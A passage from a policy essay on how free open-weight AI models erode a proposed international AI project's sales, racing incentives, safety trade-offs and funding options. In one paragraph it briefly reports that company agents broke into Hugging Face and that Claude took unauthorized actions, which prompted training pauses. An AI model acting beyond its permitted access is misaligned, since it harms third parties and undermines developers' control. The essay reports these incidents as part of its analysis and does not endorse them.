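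The income lost also depends on how much customers will pay for each index point of quality. In the simplest pricing model, halving the gap in quality halves the project's income. If customers pay only for certain hard tasks, the effect depends on how much better than the free model a model must be to do them. A project whose lead fell from 8 points to 4 would lose no income if every valuable task needed a model 3 points better than the free one, but would lose all of it if every such task needed a model 6 points better.

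### Whether competition makes a better model worth more

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages invention. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), described what is now called the replacement effect: a monopolist gains less from an invention than a competitive firm does, because part of the new profit replaces profit it already earns. A monopolist that earns 25 from its current model and would earn 27.5 from a better one gains only 2.5, while a newcomer that took the whole market with the better model would gain all 27.5. A project that has lost most of its profit to free models has little profit to replace, so Arrow's argument seems to suggest that it would try harder to innovate.

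But a free model also lowers what the better model can earn. In the earlier pricing example, raising the quality of the project's model from 100 to 110 increases revenue per potential customer from 25 to 27.5 if there is no free model, and from 2.5 to 5 if there is a free model of quality 90. The gain is 2.5 either way, so a company that compared only extra revenue with extra cost would have no new reason to hurry. A project that had to cover a fixed budget might still hurry to reduce its budget shortfall, because the same 2.5 would now double its income.

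Paid competitors can change the reward for moving ahead. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models industries in which two firms are either level or one step apart. When level firms compete harder, they earn less, so moving ahead becomes more valuable and they innovate more. A firm that is behind has to catch up before it can lead, and harder competition reduces what it would earn once level, so it innovates less. Aghion and colleagues found that patenting by British listed firms between 1973 and 1994 first rose and then fell as competition increased. The pattern may not be general, since Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship in American data.

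The earlier example with two paid sellers is similar. When both have quality 90, they earn nothing, and the first to reach 100 earns 4.16 per potential customer. But if one is already at 100, the other earns nothing by matching it and has to overtake it to earn much more. A joint project level with OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore have a strong commercial reason to race, while one several months behind might reasonably give up.

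Aghion and colleagues also include something close to the fixed gap. Whenever the leader advances another step, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology and stays one step behind. The leader therefore gains nothing from further progress and stops innovating until the follower catches up by its own efforts.

### What racing does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race that a team can win by taking less care, whereas models of innovation usually treat speed as good. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a competitor's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures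 enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

With two teams that know each other's capability, suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also the value it expects from winning. If it accepts defeat, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means

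s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead Δ is 0.2 and enmity is total (e = 1), its safety level is 0.2 and it has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity doubles the safety level. Armstrong and colleagues also find that danger generally rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about each other's capabilities. AI companies learn a lot about each other from public benchmarks.

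The paper assumes both teams have the same enmity. If their enmity differs, the same reasoning shows that the leader's safety depends on how much the *second* team minds losing. So a project with patient owners could still face pressure from a company that badly needed to win.

This race has one finish and one winner. The AI market is less extreme, because several companies make money at once and one that falls behind can release a better model later. A developer that only copies the leader cannot win the race, so free AI models would affect safety in it only by putting pressure on the leader's budget.

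### Racing with less money

Lost sales also leave the project with less money to race. Suppose sales fund half its budget and half of that income disappears. The project then has three quarters of what it needs for a leading training run. At the Blueprint's growth rate of 2.4 times a year, that pays for a run as large as the leading one about four months earlier. If the size of the run determines the project's place in the race, the project loses a lead about as long as Epoch's average lag.

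Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent about $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*. If its revenue had been a tenth lower, taking the whole shortfall out of that computing budget would have cut the budget by 17%. Anthropic could have drawn on its reserves instead, since it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. A joint project without such reserves would have to ask its member governments for the money.

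As sales fall, the project therefore has more reason to race but less money to do it with. A project that has lost a little income has some reason to hurry and can still pay for it, but one that has lost most of its income can't afford to train the better model it badly needs unless governments or lenders make up the difference.

A project short of money could still save time by testing less, releasing a model to everyone at once instead of starting with a few trusted users, or putting off security improvements that protect the model's parameters. These shortcuts cost nothing at first, so they would be the easiest way for a poor project to race.

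Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes how such a decision might arise in a company. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants to release the model, and the finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter's results. Sharma recommends that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, and decide in advance who can order a pause. In the earlier example, the project needed $1.65 billion a month above its serving costs to recover the cost of a 2028 training run. Replacing that income for 90 days would take a reserve of about $5 billion, or three quarters of the cost of the run.

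### A lead large enough to go slowly

MacAskill wants the project to move faster than its competitors for a different reason. Forethought's plan includes training runs three or ten times the usual size, which are meant to give the project time to slow down later. He expects the most dangerous period to be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and progress becomes much faster. Being able to pause during that period, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable. The larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for more control over its development.

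If the largest runs grow 2.4-fold a year, a run three times as large as its competitors' is about 15 months ahead of the trend, and one ten times as large is about two years and seven months ahead. Followers may catch up much sooner. GPT-5 used about 11 times as much training computation as Kimi K2.5, which came within 2 points of it on Epoch's index less than six months later. A tenfold advantage may therefore give a lead of closer to half a year over followers that can copy. The project could make copying harder by keeping its best model off the market, but it would also lose the sales.

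A project that depended on customers might be unable to pause even with a longer lead. Suppose it is 12 months ahead of free models and stops developing for six, while the free models keep advancing at the same rate. By the end of the pause its lead has halved, and in the simplest pricing model so has its sales income. As in the earlier sales-share example, governments could easily cover that loss if sales funded a tenth of the budget, but would have to triple their contributions if sales funded four fifths. MacAskill's plan is probably closer to the second case. Its shareholders would have paid for the lead so that the project could pause, but during a pause their shares would earn least and the project would most need new buyers for its shares.

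The project would lose much less income by pausing if it had a monopoly. MacAskill says most of the benefit comes from a monopoly on AGI development, in law or in practice, together with limits on the power of the leading country. If nobody else could approach the frontier, the project could pause and keep its present income, giving up only the growth a better model would have brought. The monopoly would also have to hold against open-weight developers, including those whose training runs were too small to need approval under the treaty.

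A lead of this length may also be too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that an international agreement is probably necessary. MacAskill's plan invites China to join, but not as a founding member. If China stayed out, the project might have months for safety work that Lifland expects to take years.

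A leader can also speed up everyone else. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field." If free models trail the project by a fixed lag, they gain a capability sooner whenever the project does. A tenfold larger training run would then give the project more time before its competitors caught up, but give everyone else less time to prepare for what free models could do.

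### How companies that need revenue slow down

AI companies have slowed parts of their work several times in 2026, at first after something had gone wrong. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kahn, 2026). After incidents of its own, Anthropic paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training later resumed, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Some people in the industry credited a public letter calling for slower development, according to Fortune (2026), which also quotes a commentator who hoped companies would next time act before losing control of their agents.

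In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. The essay committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators but left the pace of development to coordination among companies and governments, which would let companies slow down without giving up a commercial advantage. Mowshowitz similarly takes the prospectus of 26 October to mean that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but do the rest only if the whole industry did.

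The prospectus also gives a reason why slowing down alone might hurt a company. Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research", according to the filing as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If a better model makes the next one come sooner, a company that falls behind also improves more slowly, and its competitors' lead can grow by itself. Even a short delay would then hurt the company more than in the three follower cases, where each developer's pace does not depend on its position.

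Anthropic nevertheless slowed down alone a month later. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the large computation that produces the base model) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The stated purpose was to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from advancing the frontier, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

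*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At 2 points a month, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would lose 3 points. Followers with a fixed lag would lose the same six weeks when they reached that stage, so the company would regain its lead over them. Competitors making independent progress, such as OpenAI and Google, would keep their 3-point gain.

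But Anthropic continued its research during the delay. Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. The next model may come out six weeks later than planned and still contain most of the improvements that researchers made in the meantime. If so, Anthropic gave up less than six weeks of its lead, and it also slowed AI progress by less than six weeks.

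The delay is weak evidence of what a project would do when its sales fell, because Anthropic's finances were strong. Its revenue had grown by nearly half in the third quarter. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had also just raised $81 billion in a share sale. Its existing models stayed on sale, so any lost revenue would come later, when customers had expected the next model. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But according to The Next Web's timeline of an earlier six-month period in 2026, Anthropic weakened its safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model, called for an industry slowdown and then released the model anyway.

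Some ways of slowing down lose fewer sales than others. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much better new model to improve future ones. As described, this would not stop the company from selling the model in the meantime. Lifland's group estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company followed it throughout. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that a two-week waiting period could slow progress more than a six-week training delay. A joint project that needed revenue could accept such a rule more easily than a ban on releases, though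 its future models would still arrive later than those of competitors that did not follow the rule.

Amodei also wants rules that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security had improved to match, according to Ortutay. If the leaders stopped at a threshold and followers were four months behind, free models would reach the same level four months later and the frontier premium would disappear. The leaders would then have a strong commercial reason to argue that their safeguards were ready for the next level. A common limit on pace would shrink their lead without eliminating it, so companies would have less to lose by complying.

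### Whether state ownership would change the incentive

Government ownership alone would not remove the pressure to race, because the governments could still depend on the project's sales. Ownership would matter more if the governments counted benefits that a company does not. In the earlier pricing example, customers gained more from a free model than the project lost. If most of those customers live in member countries, their governments have no reason to spend heavily just to win the lost sales back.

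The same governments might value a better model more than a company would, because they would also count what customers gain above the price. With a free model of quality 90 available, improving the project's model from 100 to 110 adds 2.5 to its revenue per potential customer and 1.25 to that gain. But the benefit lasts only until a free model catches up, because after that citizens would have had the improvement anyway. A government that cared mainly about its citizens' use of AI would therefore value the improvement by what they gain from having each capability a few months earlier.

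Governments also race for non-commercial reasons, as the United States did when it raced the Soviet Union to the Moon. If members set up the project to stay ahead of a rival country, they might speed it up whenever that country made progress, even if sales were excellent. In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, public funding could make losing customers matter less to the project, but a hostile state may mind losing the race far more than a competing company does. The leader would then need a larger lead to maintain the same level of safety.

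Even with a legal duty to consider the public interest, managers must decide how much revenue to give up for it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, according to Sharma. The board and an independent trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers create much of the risk anyway. A joint project could adopt a similar rule for decisions that its managers justify by pointing to competitors.

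The project might hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models, as Forethought's plan proposes. If the contract paid them a share of sales or a bonus for each new model, their managers would have much the same reasons to hurry as they do now, even if governments owned the models. A contract that paid them the same during a pause would remove that incentive, but governments would have to be willing to pay for months in which the companies delivered no new model.

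## What a narrower project would do and who would pay for it

A project that could not afford to compete at the frontier might stop selling to the general market and keep only the work that someone has a particular reason to fund. EFAI, the seven-country laboratory in Paris, is starting out close to that position. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), calls it a public-private initiative to advance European research in sovereign AI. The private commitments that Libnanews reports come to €160 million a year, far too little for frontier training.

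### Five jobs it could keep

| Role | Main users | Likely payer | Does it need a frontier model? | Could open-weight models do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hardest tasks | Research-heavy companies and laboratories | Customers | Yes | Within months of each release |
| Guaranteed access | Ministries, hospitals, utilities | Governments, or users through standing fees | Rarely | Mostly, and already |
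| Highly reliable models | Banks, hospitals, manufacturers | Customers for the service, governments for the research | Not always | Partly, and sooner if the project publishes its methods |
| Safety research and testing | Regulators and AI developers | Governments, perhaps developers through testing fees | It needs access to one | They help with the research |
| Restricted defensive work | Security agencies, operators of infrastructure | Governments | Yes, until attackers have the same ability | Yes, but attackers would have them too |

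Selling AI only for the hardest tasks would save the least money. The project would need fewer servers and sales staff, but it would still have to pay for frontier training, and free models would catch up with each new model within three to eight months. The project might do better to choose tasks for which its rivals lack data. The International Center for Future Generations suggests building a health dataset from the anonymized records of many Europeans, which would make AI systems more useful for studying rare diseases and speeding up clinical trials. Rivals couldn't collect those records the way they can collect a model's answers to imitate it.

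Scientists could also get some of this help without a joint frontier project. In October 2026 the European Commission launched RAISE, which collects computing time, data and access to advanced models for researchers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to contribute. This arrangement costs governments little, but the companies decide what to offer.

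Guaranteed access is cheaper to provide because its users mainly want certainty. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a company can change its AI supplier, while citizens can't opt out of a tax office or health service that depends on a foreign supplier. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could buy access from leading companies instead of training its own models. One precedent it cites is the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank, a uranium reserve for countries that lose their normal supply. A similar bank for AI could keep several tested models on computers in member countries, and open-weight models could fill most of it today.

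A contract with a frontier company would add the newest capabilities, but the members would still depend on that company. This has become a heated dispute in Europe. The analyst Anton Leicht argues that Europe has valuable industrial data and skills but lacks frontier models of its own. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that tying European industry to American frontier laboratories is "a recipe for further capture". A bank of open models would at least give the members other models to use if such a contract ended.

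Abecassis and colleagues call reliable AI for regulated industries an "unmet market need". They expect high-value industries to want control over AI tools and confidence in them before using them widely. They also think countries with strong data protection and courts could act as trusted brokers. The International Center for Future Generations cites a Deloitte finding that organizations that view AI's results as reliable are 24% more likely to adopt it. This doesn't show that they would pay extra for reliability, and some may have come to trust AI because they were already using it.

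The research could still be valuable. The think tank's examples include neural networks with mathematically guaranteed limits on their outputs, and methods that make models less likely to invent facts. Researchers can do some of this work on models well behind the frontier. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* suggests such advances may be worth more to member countries than matching frontier models on every benchmark. But open-weight developers could adopt any method the project published. The project could instead charge customers for certification, support and taking on legal liability, while governments paid for the research.

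Free models would help a project that did safety research. Ho and colleagues also propose an "AI Safety Project" with its own engineers, computers and access to leading companies' models. Its researchers could test a model for dangerous abilities through an API. To study how a model works internally, they would need its parameters, but a near-frontier open-weight model would often be enough. Ho and colleagues add that safety is a public good, which private funders tend to neglect because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay.

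Their main worry is that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced models, so they suggest letting researchers hold posts in both places. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) raises the related risk that leading laboratories would do less safety research of their own. Companies already cooperate on some safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and whose AI Safety Fund pays for independent research.

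A public project could go further and test models without their developers' consent, if the law gave it access. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. If testing became mandatory, governments could charge developers for it, as medicines regulators charge drug companies.

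In cyber defence, a lead of a few months is useful even if nobody pays a premium for it. Ho and colleagues suggest that an international body could use advanced AI to fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure and study threats before other systems pose them. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about half a year at breaking into computer systems. A project with access to a frontier model would have roughly that long to find weaknesses before anyone could download a tool to exploit them. Infrastructure operators would also have to fix them in time, so money for repairs might matter as much as money for the model.

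A model that can find weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers, so the project couldn't sell it widely. The International Center for Future Generations would give such work to in-house teams with very little outside collaboration. Governments would have to pay, probably from their security budgets. They might not have to train the model, though, if a company agreed to license them a model it had held back as dangerous.

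### Finding six billion dollars a year

Suppose a project has an annual budget of $20 billion and gets 60% of it from sales, net of the cost of serving customers. Customers supply $12 billion and governments $8 billion. If net sales halve, the project has to find another $6 billion a year or do less.

With assessed contributions, the governments' total bill would rise 75%, from $8 billion to $14 billion. CERN publishes what each member owes under its own formula. The total for 2026 is 1.23 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany pays 20.4%, the United Kingdom 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia 0.17%. On the same scale, Germany would owe about $1.2 billion of the missing $6 billion, the United Kingdom $0.9 billion, France $0.8 billion and Estonia $10 million. Germany's total bill would rise from $1.6 billion to $2.9 billion a year, and the increase would be about four times what it now pays CERN.

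A project funded by government contributions would have no commercial reason to hurry a release, which suits research and testing, but it would also have little reason to make anything people want to use. Its managers would have to please the governments that renew the money, and each government might want jobs and facilities at home, as Galileo's members did. The International Center for Future Generations expects members with a lot of influence over programme funding to favour their own industries, so it would limit their representatives to high-level strategy.

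An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, at an agreed price, if it meets an agreed standard. Ho and colleagues give the example of Gavi, an alliance that uses such commitments to secure vaccines for low-income countries. Member governments could promise to buy AI services from the project for five years. If providing the services cost a fifth of what the governments paid, they would have to spend $7.5 billion a year to leave the project $6 billion for development.

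The project would receive this money only on delivery, so it would have to borrow until then and bear the loss if its model failed. This would give it a strong reason to finish on time. The standard governments set for the purchase would shape what the project worked on. If they promised to buy whichever model scored highest on benchmarks, they would be paying developers to race for the top score. If they instead required a low error rate on hospital records and a pass in an independent safety test, the project would not lose the sale when a rival released a more capable model.

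The governments would also have to decide in advance what to do if a free model met the standard first. They could keep their promise and pay $7.5 billion a year for a service that costs $1.5 billion to run. Or they could cancel, but if the contract allowed that, lenders would be reluctant to finance the project.

With fees for reserved capacity, a hospital or an electricity grid operator would pay every year to keep computers and a tested model ready, whether or not it used them. The closest idea in the proposals is the International Center for Future Generations' plan to rent out spare computers, but its customers would have no guarantee that computers would be available. To raise the full $6 billion, 1,000 public bodies and utilities would each have to pay $6 million a year on top of the cost of their reserved computers. Most would probably refuse, because they could keep an open-weight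 model on their own servers. If each paid only $1 million extra, the project would raise $1 billion, which is $5 billion too little.

Such fees would reward the project for keeping its service running but give it little reason to improve the model. The project would also be tempted to promise the same computers to several customers, since customers rarely need them at the same time. But they would if a foreign supplier cut everyone off, so the contracts should include regular drills and penalties for failure. In normal times, the project could use the idle computers for research and stop whenever a customer needed them.

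The project could combine the three methods. Reserved capacity might bring in $1 billion, purchase commitments $2 billion and higher contributions $3 billion. Contributions would then rise by about 38% instead of 75%. Taxpayers would save little, because public bodies would also pay most of the other $3 billion. But a health ministry can more easily judge whether it is getting what it paid for when it buys a particular service than when it contributes to AI development in general.

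### What happens to the monopoly

Narrowing the project would threaten the two things MacAskill values most in his Forethought plan: the monopoly on developing AGI and the limits meant to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A monopolist would gain time to slow down, and could ban especially dangerous uses of AI and speed up uses with less military or economic value. It could also more easily protect its model weights from theft.

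A narrower project would lose most of these advantages. Frontier companies would set the pace of development, and the project could ban dangerous uses only of its own models. It might keep the advantage in security, since a model with few users is easier to guard, but guarding it would achieve less if thieves could steal a better one from a company.

But a project doesn't need a large market to have a monopoly. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single secure facility that alone could train models above a set amount of computing power, with a worldwide moratorium making such training illegal everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) supports the same plan and relies on the worldwide cap to keep the facility out of a race. The monopoly would come from the ban on outsiders, so the facility could have hardly any customers and still keep it.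 If a project instead narrowed because rivals had taken its customers, those rivals would still be free to train their models, and the project would do nothing to stop them by giving up sales.

The limits on the leading country would work only if the project built AGI. Under Forethought's plan, half of the project's computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted parameters, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could use the model. The members would also set rules to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. None of this would restrain an American company that built AGI outside the project.

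They would have other kinds of leverage. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would still make essential parts of the chip supply chain, and Belfield argues that allies could threaten to put such resources into a project without the United States. Belfield calls this very much a second-best option, partly because East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. If a narrower project's testers had access to American companies' models, they could also tell member governments what those companies had built. That would help governments negotiate but would not give them the power to stop a company.

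### Staff, chips and influence

Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This doesn't show that those researchers would move. They say a partnership needs an inspiring vision, enough resources and exciting work at the leading edge to attract them. A narrower project would offer less leading-edge work. They also note that Meta had plenty of computing power and data but struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers. A project that let its leading researchers go might therefore be unable to return to the frontier later, even if governments offered more money.

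Safety and testing work can attract good people when the employer can hire quickly. The International Center for Future Generations praises Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, for cutting through red tape, while the EU's AI Office struggled to attract technical talent and a well-known leader. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, had only 36 staff in 2023, which it blamed on its small administrative team and the difficulty of finding specialists. The think tank wants the institution it proposes to be free to pay competitive salaries. That freedom matters even more for a project that can't promise to build the world's best model.

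A smaller project would need fewer chips but might wait longer for them. In Forethought's plan, one reason for the United States to join is to get the newest chips first. Governments could also promise to buy very large numbers in advance, which would make expansion less risky for manufacturers, but a narrower project could promise far less. Europe's planned data centres would not make up for this soon. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, found only about €1 billion of firm commitments when bidding opened in July, and the chips will still be American.

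The project's influence over outsiders would depend on what it could offer or refuse them. Ho and colleagues suggest giving countries access to an international body's technology if they accept its rules. That offer is worth less to a country that can download a model almost as good. Certification could work better. Ho and colleagues note that states ban flights from countries without certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization, and suggest that states could restrict AI imports similarly. The pressure from import restrictions would depend on the size of the members' markets, so the project would not need a leading model. But the restrictions would work better against companies that sell services than against free models, which anyone can download.

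### The case for giving up sales targets

A project without sales targets could be more careful. Belfield observes that competition, shareholders and limited cash push companies to develop and release AI quickly. The International Center for Future Generations worries that a public institution might also shift money towards work that produces quick results. It would reserve at least 25% of spending on staff and computing for foundational research, such as the study of how models work internally. In the $20 billion example, that minimum could be as much as $5 billion a year. Cancelling all of this research would still not cover a $6 billion shortfall.

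If the project were behind the frontier, its caution would not slow anyone else down. It would be worth funding if others used its results, for instance if companies adopted its safety methods or had to pass its tests. Publishing those methods would hurt the project's sales but make it more useful to the public. A government that paid for the work through contributions would have no reason to keep it secret, except where publishing it could help an attacker.

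Projects funded by contributions can also be slow without being any safer. *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026), from the Dutch physics institute Nikhef, reports that CERN's member states asked its management in May 2026 to prepare a decision on a new accelerator. They hope to make that decision by 2028. At the Blueprint's growth rate, a leading AI training run would become almost six times as expensive in two years. An AI project would therefore need governments to approve several years of funding at once and let its managers decide how to spend it.

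### Selling only at the top end

A mixed project could keep some sales without depending on them. In the example, suppose governments keep paying $8 billion and the project leaves the general market but keeps $2 billion of sales to its most demanding customers. Its budget falls to $10 billion, with 20% coming from sales. If those sales then halved, governments would have to pay 12.5% more to make up the loss, rather than 75% more. Nobody would have to replace the missing $6 billion, but the project would be half its original size.

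A budget of $10 billion would not keep the project at the frontier for long. One leading training run at the Blueprint's 2028 price would use up two thirds of the money, before any spending on experiments. The project would probably have to start from someone else's open-weight or licensed base model and spend its money on further training, testing and security. Further training can produce real gains, as when Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 without a new base model, but the project would depend on others for each new generation.

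The International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, proposes that the institution at first publish its models for anyone to use. If a model was too dangerous to publish, the institution would license the parameters to qualified companies in return for funding. It would run the most dangerous models itself and sell access to them, which the think tank thinks could bring in more than the institution's programmes cost. That seems optimistic for a project competing with several frontier companies. But it makes sense to charge only for the models the project has to restrict anyway, since others could soon copy the rest.

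This plan would also give the project a bad incentive. The project would earn the most from its most dangerous models, and it could make money by declaring a model too dangerous to publish. Someone with no stake in the sales should make that decision.

The members would also need a rule for spending the sales income. If they used it to reduce their own contributions, finance ministries would come to rely on it and press for more sales when sales fell. They could instead save it for new chips, which last about four years. At $2 billion a year, the project would have $8 billion to replace them after four years. A bad year for sales would mean buying fewer chips, but the project could keep paying its researchers.
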